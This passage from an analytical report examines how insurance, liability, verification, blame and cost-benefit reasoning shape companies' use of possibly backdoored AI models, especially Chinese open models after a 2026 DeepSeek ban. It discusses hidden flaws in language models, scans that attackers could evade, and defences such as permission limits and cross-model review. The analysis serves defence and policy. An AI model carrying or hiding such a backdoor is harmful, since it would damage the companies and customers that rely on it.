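The client might still spend a lot of money replacing the model as a precaution, and none of these descriptions includes cover for that. Insurance normally covers accidents, not precautions the client chooses to take. The supplier is unlikely to pay much either. OpenAI's standard terms, which CSIS quotes, limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Fenwick suggests that a company could use a captive, an insurer it owns, to fund costs that ordinary policies leave out. But that money ultimately comes from the company, so the client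 would nearly always pay for the replacement.

An insurer could in theory cover the cost of replacing an accused model, but clients' losses would be correlated whether or not the flaw was real. If one accusation led 1,000 clients to spend $100,000 each on a new model, the losses would total $100 million even if the old model had no flaw. The insurer would also need to tie payment to an event that clients couldn't control, or some would use a weak rumour to get a free upgrade. A government order like the one against DeepSeek could be that event, though it would affect every client at once.

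### Disclosing a suspicion

A company that applies for insurance must answer the insurer's questions truthfully. In Britain it must also volunteer facts it knows that would influence a careful insurer. If it conceals something important, the insurer may be able to refuse a later claim or cancel the policy. The tianpan.co blog post *Nobody Will Underwrite Your Agent* (2026) warns that some policies now make cover conditional on disclosing AI use, so a team that adds an AI agent to a product without disclosing it could cause its company to lose that cover.

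It's harder to say when a suspicion about a model is important enough to disclose. An insurer can read about the DeepSeek ban in the news, but it may not know that an applicant uses a DeepSeek model. The applicant's own test results are even harder for the insurer to discover. A careful insurer would want to know about a scanner's alarm even though it may well be false, and might raise the premium or refuse cover because of it.

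A company may have to tell its insurer if a scan of its model flags a possible hidden flaw, which gives it a reason not to scan. Insurers could weaken this incentive by requiring the same scan from every applicant, or by offering a discount for testing, whatever the result. An applicant that already suspects a flaw would be wise to disclose it in writing, since paying a higher premium is better than having a claim denied later.

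### War exclusions

Insurers commonly exclude losses from war, and they could invoke that exclusion if a state was behind a hidden flaw. The best-known test of such a clause in a cyberattack is *Merck v. ACE American Insurance*, a dispute over about $1.4 billion in losses from the 2017 NotPetya attack. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, but the lower courts ruled for Merck, a drug company, finding that the exclusion did not cover this kind of attack. CSIS notes that the parties settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

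NotPetya at least left visible damage and code for investigators to analyse. With a hidden flaw, the insurer might have to show that someone planted it, identify that person, and connect them to a government. The developer's nationality would not prove a government was involved, since an outsider or a lone employee could have planted the flaw.

A war exclusion that depends on attribution also discourages clients from publicly blaming a foreign state for a backdoor, since doing so may help the insurer avoid paying. A client would do better to describe the flaw as an accident or an ordinary crime, although calling it an accident could also void a claim under a cyber policy that requires malicious code. If courts read the exclusion narrowly, the insurer should remain liable for any loss the policy otherwise covers when nobody can prove the allegation against the state. Insurers that foresee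 this may prefer to exclude AI altogether.

### Questions about a model's origin

There is no good public evidence that insurers ask who made a client's model or where it came from. In a talk, Hopkins recommends questions for insurance applications, such as who checks the output, what training staff receive, and how the client protects the system from cyberattack. None concerns the model's developer or country of origin, although Hopkins lists data poisoning as a risk. These are one lawyer's suggestions, and individual insurers may ask more. CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley now ask structured questions about AI governance, but doesn't say whether these cover a model's origin. A 2025 survey of the Lloyd's market, which CSIS also quotes, found that insurers collected little data on AI use of any kind.

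Companies that gave up a deployment because they couldn't get insurance are just as hard to find. CSIS predicts that exclusions will slow adoption, since many businesses treat activities they can't insure as prohibited, but it gives no example of a deployment that stopped. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI, but their reason was concern about errors and malfunctions rather than lack of insurance. CSIS's prediction is still plausible for some industries. Gallagher warns that gaps in cover can make a construction company's bid unacceptable to a customer.

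### Independent verification and a public backstop

CSIS wants governments to license independent verification organisations. These expert bodies would check AI systems against agreed standards so that insurers don't have to rely on what clients tell them. The nonprofit Fathom developed the idea and paid for CSIS's report. A Connecticut law from June 2026 allows up to five such organisations in a voluntary trial from July 2027, and courts would give their findings some weight as evidence. A bill in Ohio, still in committee in early August, would go further by creating a legal presumption that the supplier of a verified system is not liable for the kinds of harm the verification covered.

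The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers similarly shopped around for lenient rating agencies. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence and could not own shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but a verifier that developers consider too strict could still lose business.

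Verification would also help less with hidden flaws than with careless management, because even a verifier with confidential access to the training records could not certify that a large language model has no backdoor. The Ohio bill could make matters worse for victims, who would need clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, material misrepresentation, or concealment of risks discovered after verification to overcome the presumption. Someone harmed by a backdoor of unknown origin would struggle to prove any of these.

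A shared database of incidents, which CSIS and Trout et al. both recommend, might be more useful. One company that finds a gap in its password checks will probably blame a programmer. If 40 companies that used the same model report the same gap, investigators have reason to suspect the model.

For the largest losses, CSIS proposes a public backstop modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents in the United States. Private insurance pays first, then a pool funded by the whole industry, and the government supports both. CSIS describes a possible AI version from a report by Trout and colleagues, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. In the pricing example, an insurer that had to cover only the first $100 million of the $1 billion loss would need a tenth as much money, but someone else would have to cover the rest.

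CSIS acknowledges that the comparison with nuclear power is imperfect. A nuclear accident happens at one known site, while a flawed model could cause losses at thousands of companies. Leung and colleagues expect a government backstop to come last among six possible arrangements, partly because no large AI disaster has yet created political pressure for one. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that the problem is so serious and expect a private market to grow as it did for cyber risks. CSIS answers that a backstop would cost nothing if they are right. That overlooks the possibility that developers and insurers may take less care if they expect the government to pay for a disaster.

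A backstop also needs a rule for when the government pays. CSIS wants the law to define the kind of model failure, the minimum total loss and the official who certifies the event. If that official had to find that a backdoor caused the losses, an unresolved allegation could delay payment for years. A rule based on total losses traced to one model within a set period would avoid the question of who planted the flaw, or whether anyone did. Victims would still need logs to show that the model caused their losses.

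## How companies decide whether to use a suspected model

If a company uses a suspect model and the suspicion proves true, it may have to bear most of the loss itself, because insurers may not pay and suppliers cap their liability. It therefore has to weigh that possible loss against what the model saves. There is a simple rule for doing this, but buyers often don't follow it.

### When the saving justifies the risk

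Suppose a model has a hidden flaw with probability p, the company would lose L if the flaw acted, and using the model would save S compared with a trusted alternative. The expected loss is pL, so the company should use the model when S is greater than pL, which means when p is below the break-even probability S/L.

Suppose the model would save a company $2 million a year and a backdoor would cost it $300 million. The break-even probability of a backdoor is 2/300, or about 0.67%. If the company puts the chance at 0.4%, its expected loss is $1.2 million, so the company should use the model. If it puts the chance at 2%, its expected loss is $6 million, so it should refuse.

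In the earlier scanning example, a clean result lowered a buyer's estimate from 2% to about 0.4%, so a scan could change this company's decision. Without a scan, the company refuses the model and gains nothing. A scan has a 93.5% chance of coming back clean, and using the model would then bring an expected gain of about $717,000, so the scan is worth up to $670,000. The scan would be worth nothing if every likely attacker could evade it.

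The company can also reduce the possible loss, L. If keeping the model away from payment systems and customer records capped the loss from a backdoor at $60 million, the expected loss at a 2% probability would fall to $1.2 million. Using the model would then be worthwhile without a scan, provided the restrictions cost less than $800,000 a year.

These figures assume that any flaw would take effect within the year. A backdoor aimed at a single bank would probably never harm a food company, so the food company could multiply its expected loss by the small chance that it is a target. As with a government's choice of supplier, only the extra risk compared with the alternative model matters.

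The rule also assumes that the company can afford to lose $300 million. A company with $50 million in assets would go bankrupt, which its owners might pay a lot to avoid. But bankruptcy also caps their loss at $50 million. A 2% chance of losing that much costs them $1 million on average, less than the $2 million saving. They could gain from using the model while customers and creditors bore most of the risk.

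### Unknown probabilities

Nobody has a reliable value for p, and people tend to avoid bets with unknown odds. The economist Daniel Ellsberg illustrated this in 1961 with two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other also holds 100 red and black balls, but nobody knows how many there are of each color. Many people choose to draw from the first urn whether the prize is for a red ball or a black one.

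No estimate of the second urn's contents justifies avoiding it for bets on both red and black. Someone who avoids it when betting on red should believe that it has fewer than 50 red balls. It would then have more than 50 black ones, making it the better urn for a bet on black. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

A suspect model resembles the second urn. A buyer's best guess might be 0.4%, with anything up to 3% plausible. A buyer who plans for 3% would expect to lose $9 million and refuse the model, even though using it would be the better choice at 0.4%. This caution is reasonable when the best guess rests on little evidence, especially since an attacker may have worked to make the model look safe. But it is inconsistent to treat the alternative model's risk as known, because nobody has a reliable figure for that model either. The buyer may overlook this if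 nobody has publicly accused the alternative of having a hidden flaw.

### Blame

The manager who chooses a model has different interests from the company. Suppose the manager would get a $1,000 bonus for the saving but lose a job worth $500,000 if a backdoor caused damage after a public warning. If the probability of such damage is 0.4%, the manager's expected loss is $2,000, so the manager refuses the model even though the company would expect to gain $800,000 from it. If an unsuspected model caused the same damage, the manager could say there had been no warning.

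Companies can be blamed for using a suspected model before anything goes wrong. In April 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees opened an investigation into Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding platform. They said the companies' decisions to build on Chinese models "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). Their main evidence against Airbnb was a public remark by its chief executive, Brian Chesky, that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Anthropic's customers also feared being associated with it after the Pentagon's designation.

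The committees' joint report followed in November. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which covers roughly the report's first 20 pages, found no allegation in them that the companies had broken any law. After this episode, other companies may decide to avoid Chinese models or to keep quiet about using them. Keeping quiet would make hidden flaws harder to trace.

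Managers can also take too much risk when they expect to avoid blame. The savings from using a suspected model appear in the next budget, but nobody may ever trace the damage from a backdoor to the choice of model.

### Switching costs

A company that already uses a suspect model has to pay to leave it. Suppose switching to another model would cost the company in the example $5 million. At a 2% yearly risk, staying saves it $2 million a year but adds $6 million in expected losses, a net cost of $4 million a year. Switching would therefore pay for itself in 15 months. A manager who looks only at this year's results would stay, while a new customer with the same information would refuse the model.

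The difficulty of replacing a model varies greatly between uses. Bot Mutiny reports that the delivery company DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. DoorDash's account suggests that the comparison fits deeply embedded models much better than others.

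A company should also count the risk that the government will force it to switch. If it sees a 20% chance of a ban within the year, a $5 million switching cost adds $1 million to the expected cost of adopting the model. This cost applies even if the model has no hidden flaw, so an accusation can reduce adoption without changing anyone's estimate of the probability that the model is flawed.

### Akerlof's market for lemons

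Suspicion can also affect how much care suppliers take. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His main example was used cars.

Suppose half of all AI suppliers screen their training data and guard their training runs, at a cost of $80,000 per customer. The other half do neither and spend $40,000. Buyers would pay $100,000 for a carefully made model and $50,000 for a careless one, but can't tell them apart, so they offer the average, $75,000. The careful suppliers lose $5,000 on every sale, and either leave the market or stop taking care. Once buyers realise that only careless models remain, they offer no more than $50,000. Buyers and careful suppliers are both worse off than if buyers could recognise a carefully made model and pay, say, $90,000 for it.

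Testing can't establish that a large language model is free of hidden flaws, and customers can't see the precautions an honest supplier pays for. A careless supplier can therefore make the same promises without taking those precautions.

Akerlof suggested several ways to limit the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. A supplier could promise to pay for any damage a backdoor causes, which would be expensive for a careless company. But the customer would have to trace the damage to the model, and the promise would be worth little if the supplier couldn't afford to pay. A brand gives its owner a reputation to lose, but that deters carelessness only if someone discovers the flaw.

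The AI market has not collapsed in the way the example describes. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send prompts to competing models, Anthropic handles about 12% of the text but receives roughly half of the spending, according to Fortune (2026). Customers are willing to pay more for better models, but they can judge the quality of answers and code themselves, so the high prices don't show that anyone is paying for protection against hidden flaws. Many Chinese developers give their models' weights away, so buyers' suspicion can't lower the price of the download. It can still reduce what the developers earn from related services, and therefore their incentive to spend money on precautions.

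### How many companies use Chinese models

Estimates of how much American companies use Chinese models range from a small fraction to more than half, depending on whether they count companies or text.

Download counts suggest wide interest in Chinese models. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report found that they accounted for 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the leading site for open models. A December 2025 report cited by The Decoder found a share of over 44% among popular new models on the site Hugging Face. But download counts don't show how much a model is used, since an engineer may download one, try it once and delete it, while a single download can serve millions of customers.

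OpenRouter's data measures actual use in tokens. Citing a CNBC investigation, Park reports on the news site Forkast that Chinese models handled 4.5% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025. Their share was at least 30% in every week from 8 February 2026 and peaked at 46%. In late July, eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cited a Bloomberg figure of about 60% and another estimate of 63% for the first week of July. The estimates differ too much to be measuring exactly the same thing, but all show a steep rise.

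Ramp, which helps businesses manage their spending, tracks their payments to platforms that offer many AI models, including open and Chinese ones. Its report *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that 5.8% of businesses that spend on AI used such platforms in June 2026, up from 4.5% in January. Of the businesses that used them, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. A later update, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, puts the share at 6.4% of businesses that spend on AI and 3.6% of all businesses. It adds that the share using open models is probably lower, because the platforms also sell access to closed models.

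Ramp's figures also exclude companies that run downloaded weights themselves. Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models in their products but told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

A small number of heavy users could explain most of the gap between tokens and spending. The median business on the platforms Ramp tracks spent $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times the $10.59 spent by the median business that buys AI. For a company with 1,000 employees, those monthly rates come to about $3 million and $127,000 a year, respectively.

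Park reports that open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. If each company could save 70% by switching all its work, the heavy user would save about $2.1 million a year and the typical company about $89,000. If a backdoor could cause a $300 million loss, switching would break even at a 0.7% chance of a backdoor for the heavy user and a 0.03% chance for the typical company. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because a backdoor has fewer chances to do damage at a company that uses little AI. Even so, a company can have good reason to avoid a suspect model simply because it would save little by switching.

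Few companies buy directly from DeepSeek. Doing so exposes their data as well as leaving them open to any flaw in the model. In *More US firms turn to China's DeepSeek over pricey Silicon Valley AI*, Shen (2026) reports that 0.3% of American businesses in Ramp's index paid DeepSeek in January 2025 and 0.1% in April 2026. In June DeepSeek topped Ramp's list of trending software suppliers, which tracks first-time purchases. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that some companies were willing to send American data to servers in China to save money. But the list measures growth, and a supplier that starts from 0.1% can grow quickly and still have few customers.

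### What companies use the models for

The named adopters include large, established companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen for document review it had previously done with Claude. The legal technology firm Harvey says the model it built on Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperformed leading American models on complex legal tasks.

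The possible harm from a flaw differs greatly between these uses. A bad summary of a support call might annoy one guest, though an assistant with access to bookings or refunds could do more harm. A flaw in legal document review could affect a court case. Cursor carries a more serious risk because it writes code that other companies put into their own products. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. Until then, a customer who had decided to avoid Chinese models could have been using one without knowing.

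Adopters mostly give price, performance and the freedom to customise as their reasons. *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) shows that the committees, in a letter to DoorDash, accepted that these advantages are real. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says that companies will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". That may be true of some, but Airbnb's use of American servers shows that a company can adopt a Chinese model and still take precautions with its data.

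Some companies avoid Chinese models for reasons other than suspicion. Jon Gordner, whose start-up Comment.io makes software for programmers and AI agents, said that "saving a few dollars on a cheaper model isn't worth it" if his team then has to spend weeks fixing mistakes. In WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, he also said that American developers currently sell their subscriptions at a large discount, and that he would start evaluating Chinese models once the discounts end. He is only one founder, but his case shows why low adoption is poor evidence that buyers fear a backdoor.

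### Whether use fell after the DeepSeek ban

By July 2026 companies had reason to expect political pressure. Cooper (2026), in *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI*, relayed a report that Washington wanted to limit private companies' use of Chinese models. In November the House committees recommended keeping these models out of federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. This remains a recommendation, and it would affect a power company much more than a delivery service.

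Five days after the DeepSeek order became public on 19 October, *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (The Star, 2026) reported that experts thought the order could influence software firms, cloud providers and other businesses. This is plausible, since a software company might drop DeepSeek from its whole product to keep selling to the government.

The available measurements show no fall in worldwide use. The table gives OpenRouter's weekly totals in trillions of tokens. The September figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and the early October figures come from Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), published in the Chinese state-run Global Times. The last two rows come from Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026)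 and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

| Week in 2026 | All models | Leading Chinese models | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 |
| 19–25 October (ban made public) | 188 | 93.5 | 22.5 |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 |

Use of DeepSeek's models also grew. Its most popular model processed 41 trillion tokens in the week of 5 October, and its top two processed about 80 trillion in the week of 16 November. Total use of Chinese models fell by 6.7% that week, but use of DeepSeek's leading model grew by 16%, so the drop doesn't indicate that customers were leaving DeepSeek.

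These numbers can't show how American companies responded. They cover customers worldwide, so growth elsewhere could hide a fall in the United States. They also leave out companies that run the models themselves or buy directly from a developer. DeepSeek had just released a new model when the ban became public, which would have increased use of its models regardless of the ban.

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) covers American businesses' spending in October but gives no separate figure for DeepSeek or for Chinese models. Customer service and support teams accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department that month, up from 0.8% in June. This growth could offset the ban, because Kharazian expects such work to suit cheaper, faster models.

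A better test would compare US government contractors with similar companies without government work, before and after 19 October. If only the contractors reduced their use of DeepSeek, the ban would be the likely cause. If both groups did, the cause might be the publicity or a competitor's new model. For now, the claim that the ban deterred private companies is a prediction.

### Precautions between use and refusal

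A company can also use a suspect model under restrictions. Four ordinary precautions each deal with a different part of the risk.

A company that runs the model on its own servers, like a government agency that does so, keeps its data from the developer and controls updates, but any backdoor in the weights remains. The company can also keep using its copy if the developer later withdraws access to newer versions. Renting servers from a cloud provider gives much the same protection if the company trusts the provider.

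Limiting the model's permissions reduces the damage a backdoor can do. A support assistant may need to read one customer's booking, but it doesn't need to read every booking or issue large refunds without approval. Blocking connections to outside addresses makes it harder for the model to send data out. Like monitoring tool calls, these limits work whatever causes the harm, but they protect less well against bad advice or unsafe code in the model's answers.

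Companies can reduce the remaining harm by reviewing the model's output. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the security gaps in a model's code. If a backdoor produced one gap worth $300 million to an attacker, review would cut the expected damage to $60 million. But if it produced ten gaps, any one of which would be enough for the attack, reviewers would have only about an 11% chance of catching them all. Review works best for output that people can check completely, such as a short calculation, and worst for large amounts of code. A second AI model can help review large amounts of output, preferably one from a different developer with a different base model, since a related model might share the flaw.

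A company that keeps a replacement model ready can switch in days instead of months if someone finds a backdoor in its current model or the government bans it. To switch that quickly, the company has to avoid building its software around one model's peculiarities, and it should regularly check that the replacement still performs well on real tasks. Switching can't undo earlier damage, such as stolen data or unsafe code that customers have installed. The company also needs a record of which model wrote which code, so that it knows what to recheck.

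These precautions cost money, which reduces the saving from a cheap model. In the original example, a company that lowered its possible loss to $60 million could spend up to $800,000 a year on precautions at a 2% risk. If it needed to spend more, it would do better to buy the trusted alternative. A company that saves only $89,000 a year could hardly pay for one engineer to look after the servers, so many small users still have to choose between using the model without precautions and not using it at all.
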